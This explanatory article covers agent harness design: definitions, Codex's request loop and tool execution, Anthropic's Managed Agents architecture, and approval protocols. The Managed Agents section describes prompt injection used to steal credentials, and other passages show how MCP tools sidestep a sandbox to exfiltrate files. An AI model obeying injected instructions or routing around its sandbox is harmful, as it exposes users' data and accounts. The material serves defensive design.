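# Separating Model, Tools and Interfaces in Language-Model Agents

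## What is an agent harness, and which of its parts can be separated?

A language-model agent is a system in which a language model selects actions and other software carries them out. People use agents for work that takes many steps, such as repairing code, searching the web and filling in forms. The software around the model is the harness, which older texts often call a scaffold. Trivedy (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, gave the formula agent = model + harness and counted everything other than the model as harness, from the standing instructions to the isolated machine on which the agent's code runs. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, uses the same division and credits Trivedy with popularizing the formula.

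The word "harness" has an older technical meaning that still causes confusion. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) traces the word from the straps that tie a draught animal to a cart, through the test harness of software engineering, to the evaluation harness of machine learning, a program that runs a system through a set of tasks and grades the results. SWE-bench, a benchmark of software-repair tasks, has an evaluation harness. An agent harness operates during a task, and what it does at one step affects the next. A single experiment can use both, with the evaluation harness starting the agent on each task and scoring the result.

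### From a model to an agent

A language model on its own is a function, which *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) writes as $y = LM(c)$. Each call takes a context $c$, returns an output $y$, and then ends. The function depends on the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed once the model is in use. In training, the model first learns language in general from large amounts of text. Post-training follows, and for agents it consists mostly of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks with tools and training reinforces whatever led to success. The context has a maximum length, called the context window. Anything outside both that window and the weights has no effect on the output.

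Suppose a programmer asks a bare model to fix the failing tests in auth.ts, a source code file. The model can output a plausible patch, but it cannot read the file, run the tests or write the patch to disk. Trivedy writes that a model cannot keep durable state between interactions, execute code, obtain current information or install the software a job requires. Even a chatbot needs a small program around the model that stores the earlier messages and sends them to the model with each new one.

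To repair the file, the model also needs a way to express an action. This is usually a tool call, which is structured output that names a tool (a file reader, say) and supplies its arguments. Other software has to recognize the tool call, execute it and put the result into the next context. The agent loop repeats four steps: build the input, call the model, execute the tool call and return the result.

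Macedo proposes four conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for a harness: an agent loop, an interface through which the model can alter an external environment, management of what enters and leaves the context, and at least one control mechanism that works whether or not the model cooperates. Macedo defends each condition by describing what happens without it. Without the loop, the system answers once and stops. Without tools, it cannot change the code. Without context management, test output and file contents pile up and dilute the useful information, and without controls, nothing catches a false report of success. A cap on tool calls counts as a control mechanism, but a line in a log does not, because it doesn't affect the course of the run. A user interface is optional. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, count interface controls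 as part of the harness. This is compatible with Macedo's view, because a harness can lack a screen even though an approval button, where a screen has one, is part of the harness.

Macedo's context condition requires the selection of context to depend on the content of the task, so a program that only cuts off old text when the window fills up does not qualify. This excludes a bare loop with a shell and a turn limit, even though such a loop can repair a small bug. For inspecting agents, it seems better to count these crude cases as harnesses and then ask how they work.

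### One bug fix in three procedures

A definition that does this comes from Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, who needed one precise enough to compare harnesses on medical tasks. They define a harness $h$ as a triple of procedures $(C, U, T)$. $C$ builds the context, $U$ executes the action and updates the state, and $T$ is the stopping rule. An agent is the pair $(m, h)$, a model together with a harness. Starting from an initial state $s_0$, and for as long as $T(s_t) = 0$, the harness repeats this chain:

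$$s_t \;\xrightarrow{\;C\;}\; c_t \;\xrightarrow{\;\pi_m\;}\; a_t \;\xrightarrow{\;U\;}\; (o_t,\, s_{t+1})$$

The state $s_t$ contains the history so far, the files, any plan, the condition of the environment and the remaining budget. The model's probability distribution over responses to the context $c_t$ is $\pi_m$, and $a_t$ is a response sampled from it. $U$ takes that response, the state $s_t$ and the task as inputs. The observation $o_t$ is whatever comes back, such as the output of a command.

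Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a suitable example run in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent receives the request above and completes the work in three steps.

1. $C$ assembles the standing instructions, the descriptions of the tools and the request. The model outputs a call to the shell tool with the command that runs the tests. $U$ executes the command, which reports three failures, and adds the call and its output to the history. The response contained a tool call, so $T$ returns 0 and the loop continues.
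2. $C$ builds a longer context that now includes the failures. The model outputs calls to read auth.ts and the matching test file. $U$ fetches both and appends their contents. $T$ returns 0.
3. With the code now in the context, the model outputs an edit to auth.ts and then a second test command. $U$ changes the file on disk and runs the tests, and all three pass. $T$ returns 0 once more.

$C$ then builds a fourth context, and the model responds with only a sentence reporting that the bug is fixed. Claude Code ordinarily stops when a response contains no tool call, so $T$ returns 1 and the run ends. The recorded sequence of model outputs, tool calls and results is called the trace.

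The model produced only text in all four calls, and every change to the project happened inside $U$. The stopping rule is a short piece of code that belongs wholly to the harness, but when it fires depends on the model's output. A developer can add a turn limit that applies regardless of the output, and a limit of two would have ended this run before the edit. The basic rule also doesn't check the final sentence, so the same sentence would have ended the loop even if the tests had still been failing. The smallest harness that Macedo describes avoids this problem by re-running the test suite at each step and declaring success only if the suite passes.

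$C$, $U$ and $T$ divide the loop by role, but the mechanisms of a harness span these roles. Compaction, for example, replaces a long history with a shorter one when the context window is nearly full. Wang and colleagues place the summarizing step in $U$, and in their study the acting model also writes the summaries. $U$ therefore includes model calls, even though the model and the harness are separate terms in the formula. Tool exposure involves both $C$ and $U$, because replacing the full list of tools in the context with a search function changes the descriptions in $C$ and the routing in $U$.

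### Eight components

Three procedures are enough to run an agent on paper, but they are too coarse to explain to an outsider how a particular product works. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides the harness into eight components, meant as headings for a proposed standard record of harness configurations. It excludes the model's weights and training data from the harness, as well as the target environment, so the tool that edits auth.ts is part of the harness, while the file itself is part of the environment. The table applies these components to the bug fix, with typical settings where the documented run specifies none.

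| Component | What it covers | In the bug fix |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and planning | Splitting up the task, ordering actions, branching, stopping | A single loop; the model's outputs set the order of steps |
| Context and memory | Information available to the model, and what persists across turns or sessions | The accumulated test output and file contents |
| Tool and action interfaces | The available actions, and how model output turns into action | Shell, file reader, file editor |
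| Operational knowledge | Persistent instructions and procedures | A project file with the instruction to run the tests after each edit |
| Sandboxing | Limits on files, network and processes | Shell commands can write only inside the project folder |
| Permission model | Which actions run automatically, need approval or are off limits | Reading is automatic; deleting a file needs approval |
| Verification, evaluation and observability | Checks on outputs, and records for diagnosis | A compulsory test run before the agent can finish; the trace |
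| Execution runtime and lifecycle management | Checkpoints, retries, timeouts | A time limit on the test command |

To be listed, a component must recur across systems, correspond to a separable mechanism or failure boundary, and plausibly affect capability, safety, auditability or cost. The failure boundary is the most useful criterion for distinguishing neighbouring components, because it means that either one can fail while the other works correctly.

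Sandboxing and permissions can be separated, although both restrict what an agent does and a product brochure might describe them together. The sandbox is an isolated environment with a technically enforced boundary, and permission rules determine which actions inside that boundary go ahead without anyone's approval. If the rules allow deletions, an agent confined to the project folder can erase everything in it even though the sandbox is working perfectly. If a process escapes from the sandbox, even a very cautious approval policy cannot contain it. When a vendor reports a single "security layer", a buyer cannot tell which of these failures the product is exposed to. Gertler and colleagues separate operational knowledge from context for the same reason. An agent may have all the relevant files and stall because it lacks a procedure, or have the right procedure and go wrong because a document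 is out of date.

Some of the other boundaries seem less clear. Stopping comes under orchestration when the task is complete and under the runtime when a time limit expires, so the single procedure $T$ is split between two components. "Orchestration and planning" also covers very little harness code in the bug fix, where only the model's output determined that the tests came first, then the reading, then the edit. Gertler and colleagues present the list as provisional. Their evidence comes from coding agents, they treat the list's extension to other kinds of work as a hypothesis, and they would revise the list if independent researchers could not apply it consistently.

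*Harness Engineering* uses Macedo's core definition but lists seven subsystems instead of eight components. This difference matters less than it might seem, because the eight components are functions, and a product may implement several of them in the same piece of code or spread one across much of the program.

### Three senses of "separate"

That two functions can fail independently leaves open how the code is organized and what it would take to change or understand either of them. The classic treatment of the question is much older than language models. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, lists the benefits that programmers expect from dividing a program into modules: different groups can write them with little communication, one module can change drastically while the others stay as they are, and a reader can study the system one module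 at a time. Applied to a harness, this yields three things that "separate" can mean:

- A part sits in its own code module, with a defined interface to the others.
- Someone can replace the part without changing the rest.
- Someone can understand the part without studying the rest.

Parnas used a small indexing program to show that dividing a system into modules doesn't guarantee that each can be changed or understood separately. The program reads lines of text, forms every rotation of each line by moving words from the front to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. The conventional design has one module for each processing step (input, rotation, sorting, output) and another that runs them in sequence. The modules are small and have well-defined interfaces, but they all work directly on the same tables in memory. A decision to store the lines differently therefore forces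 changes in every module, and a reader who wants to understand the output module also has to learn something about input, rotation and sorting. In the alternative design, one module hides the storage format from the others, so the same change affects only that module. Parnas also judged this design easier to understand, though he called that judgment subjective. The two designs could even produce identical running programs, so an observer can't tell from a system's behaviour how well it is divided for change or study.

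The parts of a harness do not always have their own modules in the code. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* describes ordinary harness code as a mixture of policy (what should happen) and mechanism (the machinery that makes it happen). For instance, a function that runs shell commands might also contain the list of forbidden commands. The product would then have a permission model but no separate module for it.

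A program can also keep running after a part is replaced but work less well. A developer can switch the model in Claude Code by setting one option, without changing any other code. But Trivedy points out that companies post-train models with their own harnesses in the loop, and that changing a tool's logic can then lower performance. Gertler and colleagues concede that the boundary between model and harness is not always sharp. A model's dependence on a particular harness is in its weights, so inspecting the interface between the two would not reveal it.

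Understanding a part alone is the most demanding of the three. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, argues that the parts of a harness form a coupled runtime, and that their interaction determines whether a model's capability turns into finished work. Suppose, for example, that the programmer opens the session by telling the agent to leave the test file alone. Anthropic warns that instructions from early in a conversation may not survive compaction, and advises developers to put lasting rules in a project file that Claude Code inserts into every request. A developer could rewrite the compaction routine without editing the tools or the permission rules. But to predict whether the programmer's instruction still has any effect eighty turns later, the developer would need to know where the programmer wrote it, how much output the tools have produced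 since, and what the summary kept.

A permission rule is about the easiest part of a harness to read, but it only partly determines what the agent does next. When Claude Code blocks a tool call, it returns a rejection message to the model as the result of the call. According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Someone who reads the rule can tell which call will fail, but to predict the next call they would also need to know the model, the other available tools and the rest of the context.

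## How does a model's output become an action?

In the bug fix, the model output a tool call and the harness changed a file. Several programs run between those two events, some on the user's machine, some on the model provider's servers, and some on computers that belong to neither. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is a convenient example because its harness is open source and one of its engineers has described it step by step. That description, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), covers the version that runs in a terminal, as it worked in January 2026.

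### One request through Codex

In Bolin's example, a user types a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. Codex puts this sentence inside a much larger request to the Responses API, the web interface through which programs use OpenAI's models. Three fields of that request matter here:

- `instructions` contains general directions for the agent. Codex takes them from a file if the user's settings name one, and otherwise uses a text that OpenAI wrote for the particular model and ships with Codex.
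- `tools` contains the tool schemas, meaning the name, description and argument format of each tool. The list combines Codex's own tools, tools that the API provides, and tools that the user has added, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which outside programs offer tools and data to an agent.
- `input` contains a list of items that grows during the run. The user's sentence is the last item at the start, and Codex puts up to four others before it.

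OpenAI's server turns the three fields into the prompt, the full text that the model receives. It puts its own system message first, followed by the tools, the instructions and the input. Each message also has a role, which indicates how much weight the model should give it. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant.

| Part of the first prompt, in order | Who determines the content |
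|---|---|
| System message | OpenAI's server |
| Tool schemas | Codex, which assembles the list from the three sources above |
| Instructions | OpenAI's text for the model, or the user's replacement |
| Sandbox and permission rules (developer role) | Codex, from templates and the current settings |
| Developer instructions (developer role, optional) | The user, in the settings file |
| User instructions (user role, optional) | Texts that Codex gathers from several sources |
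| Current folder and shell (user role) | Codex |
| The request itself (user role) | The person at the keyboard |

An outsider with the source code, the user's settings and files, and the schemas from any MCP servers could therefore reconstruct the content of everything here except the system message. However, a message's role doesn't reliably show who wrote it. Codex writes the message about the current folder, but that message has the same role as the user's request. Users can also point Codex at a different server that implements the same API. Bolin notes that such a server could build the prompt differently, which would change the model's input without any change to Codex.

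The model's first response contains a reasoning item and a tool call. The reasoning item has a readable summary and an encrypted part that OpenAI's server can decrypt. The tool call, an item of type `function_call`, names the `shell` tool and carries an identifier. Its arguments are the folder to work in and a command that prints the README file. At this point nothing has happened on the user's computer. Codex then reads the item, starts the command as a process and captures what it prints in a new item of type `function_call_output`. This item has the same identifier as the call, so that each output can be matched to its call when a response contains several.

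Codex then sends a second request containing everything in the first one, followed by the reasoning item, the call and the output. The model can now output an edit, because the contents of the README are in its context. The cycle continues until the model outputs an ordinary message to the user, in this case a report that it has added the diagram. Codex displays the message and waits. When the user objects that something is missing from the diagram, Codex appends the report and the objection to the list and begins the cycle again.

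Since Codex only appends to the prompt, each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, and the server can reuse the computation it has already done on that part. If every step adds $k$ tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), the prompts of $n$ calls contain about $k + 2k + \dots + nk = k\,n(n+1)/2$ tokens in total. With reuse, the server has to process only about $kn$ tokens. For 100 calls at 500 tokens per step, this reduces the number of tokens processed from about 2.5 million to 50,000.

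This reuse of stored computation affects how Codex handles a change of rules. If the user alters the sandbox settings halfway through, Codex adds a new permission message at the end and leaves the old one in place, because editing the old one would make the stored computation useless. The order of the tools matters too, and an early version of Codex lost the benefit of reuse because it listed MCP tools in an inconsistent order. Adding new messages instead of editing old ones also helps anyone who reads the input later, because both sets of rules remain there in the order in which they applied, at least until compaction replaces the list.

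In January, Codex sent the whole history each time, so a single request contained everything the client had contributed to the model's input. In April, Yu and Nathan (2026) reported in *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* that Codex had moved most of its traffic to a persistent connection. The client now sends only the new items and the previous response's identifier over this connection, and the server keeps the earlier items in memory. OpenAI made the change for speed, and agent loops became up to 40% faster. The loop is unchanged, but a single captured request may now contain only one tool output, so anyone rebuilding the prompt also has to collect the earlier requests.

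### From tokens to a tool call

The `function_call` item that Codex receives is already a translation of the model's output tokens. Users of the Responses API never see this translation, but OpenAI documents it for gpt-oss, a family of models with downloadable weights, because anyone who runs those models must do it themselves.

A gpt-oss model starts each message with a header. In a tool call, the header contains the recipient, such as a weather function, and may specify that the content is JSON, a standard notation for structured data. The content is the function's arguments, such as the name of a city. The model ends the message with a special marker for tool calls. The serving software stops generation at this marker, extracts the function's name and arguments, and passes them on for execution. It then adds the result as a message with the tool as author, and the model resumes generating.

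The model learned this format in training, and mistakes in the surrounding software can make a good model look bad. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*, a guide for companies that host the models, warns that a wrongly formatted prompt will at least worsen function calling. Hosts also have to return the model's reasoning to it between tool calls, and not every API has a standard field for it. Two companies can therefore serve identical weights and get different results on tasks that use tools, even with the same agent.

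A correctly formatted message can still have faulty arguments. It might leave out a required city, for example. Software can check the arguments and send back an error, or it can prevent the fault by restricting which tokens the model may output. OpenAI's *Function calling* recommends strict mode, which takes the second approach and makes arguments conform to the tool's schema. Developers can also supply their own grammar, such as one that permits only dates in a particular format. Strict mode and custom grammars constrain only the form of the output. A command to delete the wrong folder can still satisfy a shell tool's schema, and OpenAI warns that a badly designed grammar can lead to output that is syntactically valid but wrong in meaning.

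A single output can also lead to many actions. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a feature in which the model writes a short JavaScript program that calls tools. OpenAI runs the program in an isolated environment without direct network access, and the program pauses whenever it needs a function that belongs to the developer's application. In the documentation's example, a program requests a product's stock level and demand, receives 42 and 31, and calculates a shortage of zero. The application executes both calls in the usual way, and each call carries a field that links it to the program. But the model chooses the calls in advance, when it writes the code, and receives only what the program returns. A later call can therefore depend on an intermediate result that never entered the model's context. For that reason, OpenAI recommends ordinary calls when each result should influence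 the next decision, and by default for writing data or for actions that need approval.

### Where the tools run

Bolin's sample request lists four tools. They sit side by side in the `tools` field, but different computers or processes execute them.

| Tool | Where it runs | Does the Codex sandbox cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| `shell`, which runs commands | A process that Codex starts on the user's machine | Yes |
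| `update_plan`, which records the agent's task list | Inside the Codex harness | No; it starts no command |
| `web_search` | OpenAI's servers | No |
| A weather forecast tool, added through MCP | The MCP server, on the user's machine or elsewhere | No |

According to Bolin, the sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, and MCP servers must enforce their own limits. OpenAI's current documentation, *Sandbox*, explains that programs started by a command inherit the same restrictions, so a test runner cannot write to a folder if the shell cannot. The operating system enforces these restrictions through a built-in framework on macOS and a separate isolation program on Linux.

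Suppose a user keeps the default settings, which block network access and restrict writing to the project folder, and also connects an MCP server for email. A shell command that tries to send a project file to a stranger will fail, but a call to the email tool with the file's text as an argument can succeed, because the server is a separate program with its own connection. The call may still need the user's approval. OpenAI states that Codex always requires approval for calls to MCP tools labelled as destructive, but this safeguard relies on the server's author to label the tool correctly. The statement "the agent runs in a sandbox" therefore describes only one row of the table, and a buyer would need the other rows to know what the agent can reach.

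The harness can also run in different places. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) announced the Codex harness as a service that runs on OpenAI's servers and lets developers choose where the agent's commands run. OpenAI's *Architecture* divides such a system into the harness, the environment and the developer's application. Shell commands run in the environment, which can be a rented sandbox or a laptop. Developers can also omit the environment, but then the built-in shell is unavailable. The developer's own functions run in the application, and the agent may wait indefinitely if the application goes down.

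OpenAI's *Sandbox security* explains that some MCP tools connect from the environment and others from OpenAI's service. The developer has to set network rules accordingly, because a firewall around the environment will stop the first kind of connection but not the second, even if the two tools have identical schemas.

### Managed Agents: three services instead of one container

Anthropic had introduced a similar division five months earlier in Managed Agents, its service for running long tasks on Anthropic's infrastructure. The first version put the whole agent into one container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes. *Scaling Managed Agents*, an Anthropic engineering account from April 2026, acknowledges that this design was simple, since the harness could edit files directly and nobody had to design interfaces between services.

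When a session got stuck, engineers could observe it only through the stream of events from its container. A bug in the harness, data loss in the stream and an offline container all looked the same there, although a bug required a code change and an offline container had to be replaced. To find out which fault had occurred, an engineer had to open a shell inside the container. But the container often held customer data, so Anthropic concluded that it essentially had no way to debug these sessions. In the terms of Gertler and colleagues, the parts had separate failure boundaries, but no one could tell from outside which part had failed. When a container failed, its session was also lost.

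The new design has three services, with a narrow interface between each pair:

- The session is a log of everything that has happened. The harness can add events to it but cannot change old ones.
- The harness is the loop that calls Claude and routes its tool calls. Anthropic uses the word more narrowly here than Trivedy does, for whom the log and the sandbox would be part of the harness too.
- The sandbox is the environment in which Claude's code runs and in which it edits files.

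The harness reaches every sandbox and tool through one call, `execute(name, input) → string`, which takes a tool's name and some input and returns a string. Because nothing else passes between them, the same harness code works with a container, a phone or a game emulator. Customers who want Claude to work inside their private networks can now host just the sandbox. Previously, they had to connect those networks to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves.

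Recovery from a crash depends on which part fails. If a container dies during a command, the harness returns the failure to Claude as a tool error. If Claude tries again, the harness can create a new container from a standard recipe with `provision({resources})`. If the harness dies, a new one starts with `wake(sessionId)`, fetches the log with `getSession(id)`, and continues from the last event. The old harness recorded events in that log with `emitEvent(id, event)` as it worked, so the new one needs nothing else from it.

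Like any system that recovers from a log, this procedure is vulnerable if the harness crashes after the sandbox has run a command but before the result reaches the log. The new harness would then find a call without a result, and repeating that call could send an email twice. Anthropic's account does not cover this case. In its guidance for programs that call tools, OpenAI addresses the general problem by asking developers to design functions so that a repeated call does no further harm.

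The log also differs from the model's context. Compaction can remove material from the context that a later step may need, but the full events stay in the log. The harness can retrieve any stretch of them with `getEvents()`, such as the events just before a particular action, and may rearrange or trim them before passing them to the model. Because the model may receive only a selection of the log, a reader who wants to know what Claude saw at a given step needs the harness's selection rules as well as the events.

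The separation also changed where Anthropic keeps credentials, such as the access tokens for a customer's code repository. In the single container, any code Claude generated could access them. An attacker could use prompt injection, planting instructions in text that the agent will read, to get Claude to look up the tokens in its own environment. With stolen tokens, the attacker could start new sessions without restrictions. Anthropic considered limiting the tokens' permissions, but this would have relied on a guess about how little Claude could do with a limited token, so it moved the tokens out of the sandbox instead. For MCP tools, Claude's call goes to a proxy, which fetches the credentials from a vault and contacts the outside service, so neither the sandbox nor the harness holds them.

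Anthropic handled repository access differently at first. According to the April account, the service uses the token to copy the repository into the sandbox, then connects the token to the local Git configuration so that the agent can upload changes without handling it. The account does not explain how this keeps the token from code that can read the configuration. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), published in June, lists repository tokens among the credentials that stay in the vault until a proxy needs them, which is easier to defend. OpenAI's hosted agents keep one key where generated code can read it, but that key only permits an environment to connect to the service. These arrangements all protect against theft, but an injected instruction could still get the agent to make a harmful call through the proxy, which would attach the genuine credentials.

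Splitting the services also made sessions start faster. Previously, each session had to wait for its container to start, copy the repository and load pending events before Claude could produce anything, even if the task required no code. Now Claude can begin at once, and the harness requests a container only if a tool call needs one. The time to first token fell by roughly 60% at the median and by more than 90% at the 95th percentile. Anthropic doesn't give the times in seconds, and the figures don't measure how long a whole task takes. Sessions that need a container still have to set one up later.

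Anthropic can now replace each of the three services without changing the others. The design is less helpful for understanding one part on its own, because an interface that accepts any name and any input reveals almost nothing about what the tools behind it do. Anthropic also groups Claude and its loop together as the "brain" and separates them from the "hands" that act, so the dividing line does not fall between model and harness.

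### Thirteen agents, five loop patterns

Codex and Managed Agents both leave the order of actions largely to the model and receive its tool calls in a structured form. Some other agents do neither. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, April 2026) compares the source code of 13 open-source coding agents, including Codex. Rombaut started with 22 candidates and excluded four that were not specifically for coding and five, including Claude Code, whose source was not available.

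Rombaut studied one exact version of each agent and traced its main loop through the code. A trial on two very different agents, Aider and OpenHands, produced nine headings for the comparison, and the list later grew to twelve. Under each heading, Rombaut recorded what the code does, how to classify it, and the file and line as evidence. Rombaut used language models to help navigate the code and checked the resulting observations against the source. A later check of 296 claims confirmed 267, corrected 19 (mostly line numbers) and accepted 10 as minor simplifications.

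One person did both the analysis and the check, so nobody has independently tested the classifications, although the exact references make that fairly easy to do. Reading code also shows what an agent can do but not what it usually does. Rombaut ran no benchmarks and makes no claim about which designs work best.

The study identifies five basic loop patterns:

- *ReAct*: the basic agent loop, with reasoning between the tool calls. This is the main structure of seven agents, including Codex.
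- *Generate-test-repair*: the harness runs checks after an edit and returns any failures to the model. Aider does this with code-style checks and tests, up to a set number of rounds.
- *Plan-execute*: one step produces a plan and later steps carry it out. A mode of Aider in which one model receives another's plan and writes the edits fits this description.
- *Multi-attempt retry*: the agent makes several complete attempts. In SWE-agent, a reviewing model then selects the best, and each attempt can use a different model.
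- *Tree search*: the harness explores alternative actions from the same intermediate state. Moatless Tools gives each branch a score between −100 and +100 and uses the scores to decide where to search next.

Eleven of the 13 agents combine two or more of these, so a label such as "ReAct agent" leaves out much of the design. It also doesn't specify whether the model, the user or the code chooses the next step. The model chooses it in nine agents. In Aider, the user selects the files and starts every round. In Agentless and AutoCodeRover, the code fixes the sequence of stages and calls the model within them. In Prometheus, the model chooses tools within a stage, and code controls the move to the next stage.

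Agents differ just as much in whether a developer can replace the loop without rewriting the agent. Moatless Tools has a component that performs a single step, which is one model call and the resulting actions. That component works unchanged under a simple loop or a tree search, and a setting selects between them. DARS-Agent adds tree search to SWE-agent, which has no such division. Its agent class is a 1,382-line parallel version copied from SWE-agent's 700-line class, so developers now have to repeat a bug fix in either project by hand in the other.

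Tree search also complicates the idea of an action, because the harness must be able to return to an earlier state after the agent has changed something. DARS-Agent resets its container and repeats every action up to the branching point, which becomes slow deep in the tree. Moatless Tools can instead keep edits in memory, so a successful edit call during the search changes only a copy and not the files on disk. Most of those copies never become part of the final answer.

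### Reading the output

Rombaut found an equally wide range of methods for extracting an action from the model's output. Many agents, including Codex, use a provider's function-calling API. Others search the text for a pattern or tags. SWE-agent has ten interchangeable parsers so that the same tools work with models that format their output differently. When mini-swe-agent, a deliberately minimal agent from the same team, cannot parse an output, it raises a format error and adds the error message to the history.

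Aider gives the model no tools. The model writes its edits as text, and Aider extracts them using one of 13 formats, which it selects to suit the model. The format is part of the harness, so the harness changes with the model even when the user changes nothing else.

AutoCodeRover puts a second model call between the output and the action. When it searches for the source of a bug, the first call describes in ordinary prose which search tools to use, and the second converts that prose into a structured tool call, with up to five retries. A search can last 15 rounds, so this can add 15 or more calls to a run. The first call doesn't have to follow a strict format, but meaning can be lost in the conversion. If AutoCodeRover searches for the wrong function, the mistake may be in the original prose or in the conversion, and a reader couldn't tell which from a record of the executed searches alone.

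Five of the agents have settled on much the same editing tool, which takes a passage of existing text and a replacement for it. Rombaut attributes this to experience showing that models are more reliable when they quote the old text than when they cite line numbers. The method can also catch errors, because the edit fails if the quoted text isn't in the file. An agent that returns the failure to the model gives it a chance to try again.

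Agentless uses this tool without the check. It runs a fixed series of ten stages, which narrow down the location of the bug, generate candidate patches (20 by default) and choose one by majority vote. When it works with Anthropic's models, it offers them the text-replacement tool and answers every call with "File is successfully edited". No file has changed at that point. The harness collects the arguments of the calls and applies the edits afterwards. Agentless uses the tool-calling interface only to get edits in a structured form, which is reasonable because the model never runs a command or inspects a result.

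The model cannot detect a failed edit because the confirmation is a fixed string. If the model quotes a line that does not exist, it still receives a success message, and later edits in the same exchange may build on a change that was never made. A trace would contain a call and a confirmation, just as it would if the file had been edited, so a reader has to open the source code to find out that the confirmation is fixed.

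## How do people see and approve what an agent does?

People follow and steer an agent through a client, such as a terminal window, a code editor or a web page. The client receives events from the run, displays some of them, and sends the person's messages and decisions back to the harness. In Codex, this traffic passes through the App Server. *Unlocking the Codex harness* (Chen, February 2026) explains the server's design, and OpenAI's *Codex App Server* documents the individual messages.

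"App Server" refers to both a protocol and the long-running process that implements it. The process also contains the harness's core code. The messages follow JSON-RPC, a convention for writing requests, responses and one-way notifications as JSON. Either side can send a request, so the server can send the user a question during a task.

### One turn in a code editor

The protocol divides a conversation into three units:

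- An *item* is a single input or output, such as a user message, a command, a file edit or a piece of reasoning. The server announces when an item starts and when it is complete, and can stream its content in between.
- A *turn* is one user input and all the work that follows from it.
- A *thread* is the whole conversation. Codex stores its history so that a client can reconnect to it, resume it or branch off from it.

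In Chen's example, a user asks Codex to "run tests and summarize failures". In OpenAI's extension for the editor VS Code, the exchange goes as follows:

1. The extension sends an `initialize` request with its name and version, and the server replies. The extension then sends `thread/start` and `turn/start`, the second of which contains the user's sentence.
2. The server reports that the thread and the turn have started, and returns the user's sentence as the first item.
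3. The model outputs a tool call with the command `pnpm test`, which runs the project's tests. The server sends `item/started` with the command and the folder. Nothing has run yet.
4. If the settings require approval, the server sends `item/commandExecution/requestApproval` with a short reason, and the turn pauses.
5. The extension displays the question with three possible answers: yes, yes without asking again for commands that start with `pnpm test`, and no. It returns the user's choice, and the server confirms that the request is closed.
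6. After a yes, the harness runs the command and sends `item/completed` with the result. After a no, the item ends with the status `declined`.
7. The model's final message arrives in two pieces, "ran 3 tests." and "all passed". The server then sends `turn/completed`.

The client now has two accounts of the test run, the command item and the model's message. The command item can include the test program's output and its exit code, a number that indicates success or failure. "All passed" is only text from the model, so if the client showed nothing else, the user couldn't tell if the run had failed.

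### How events reach the screen

Software translates the model's reply twice before it appears in the editor. Bolin explains that OpenAI's server streams the model's output as events, which Codex republishes as internal events. Some of these only help to display text as it arrives, while others become part of the model's next input. The App Server then converts the internal events into notifications for the client. For example, a text fragment that leaves OpenAI's server as `response.output_text.delta` reaches the editor as `item/agentMessage/delta`.

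Chen describes the result as a small, stable set of notifications that clients can display directly. The notifications need to be stable because other companies also build clients and update them on their own schedules. Apple's Xcode, for example, can keep an old client and connect it to a newer App Server, which might have a better compaction routine. The agent's behaviour can therefore change while the client looks the same. OpenAI's VS Code extension avoids this by shipping with one tested version of the server.

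The translation layer keeps most, but not all, display work out of the harness's core. In the code change *Add v2 command execution approval flow*, Lin aimed to change the core as little as possible and to translate events it already produced. Lin still had to add fields to the core event that marks the end of a command.

Until this year, the terminal client bypassed the translation by running in the same process as the agent loop and using the harness's internal data types. This sped up early development but made the terminal a special case. Chen announced a plan to make it an ordinary client that starts a separate App Server and receives the same events and approval requests as an editor. The agent could then run on a remote machine and keep working while the user's laptop was asleep.

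According to a developer's note of 13 March in the project's *Commit Graph* (2026), the App Server did not yet expose everything the terminal needed, so for a time the terminal had to combine the old and new routes. The new arrangement became the default on 26 March (Vaughan, *Codex App-Server TUI*, 2026). The same release fixed a bug that displayed live reasoning twice.

Besides displaying events, a client can set the sandbox and approval rules for a turn. It can also run a shell command outside the sandbox with full access, which OpenAI says clients should offer only for commands that the user explicitly starts. It can use `thread/inject_items` to add material to the history that the model receives, without any user message. OpenAI's example adds a message with the assistant role, so the model's context can contain an "assistant" message that no model produced in that conversation. The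 harness's version and settings are therefore not enough to explain a run, because the client may have changed both the rules and the input.

### Protocols that several agents share

OpenAI first tried to connect the VS Code extension to Codex through MCP, with Codex as the server, so the editor would have called the agent much as an agent calls a tool. But the extension also had to let the user explore the workspace, follow the agent's progress and see diffs, which compare the old and new versions of a file. Chen writes that MCP's semantics proved difficult to maintain in a way that made sense for an editor, so OpenAI wrote a protocol modelled on the terminal's loop. Codex can still run as an MCP server for programs that need it as one tool among others, but those programs get only the interactions that MCP can express.

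Chen similarly argues that protocols covering agents from several vendors often converge on the features all the agents share, and that richer interactions that depend on one vendor's tools or sessions become harder to represent. OpenAI has an interest in this argument, since it wants other companies to build on the App Server. Readers can check this claim against the Agent Client Protocol (ACP), an open protocol between coding agents and their clients. Version 2 of ACP's *Tool Calls* specifies how an agent reports its actions and requests permission, and Schmid's *The Agent Client Protocol Overview* lists the other updates an agent can stream, including its plan and its reasoning.

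| What the client can receive | Codex App Server | ACP |
|---|---|---|
| A command | Command, folder and status; output, exit code and duration where available | Title, category and status; optionally a terminal view with the command, folder, output and exit status |
| A file edit | Path, type of change and diff for each file; one combined diff for the turn | Path and operation for each file; the text of the changes is optional |
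| Reasoning | Summaries, and raw text if the model supports it | Chunks of text |
| A request for approval | A command, a file change or access to a network address | A title and a list of answers; optionally a description and details of the action |
| One vendor's special features | Built in, such as Codex's code-review mode | Custom categories and a free `_meta` field |

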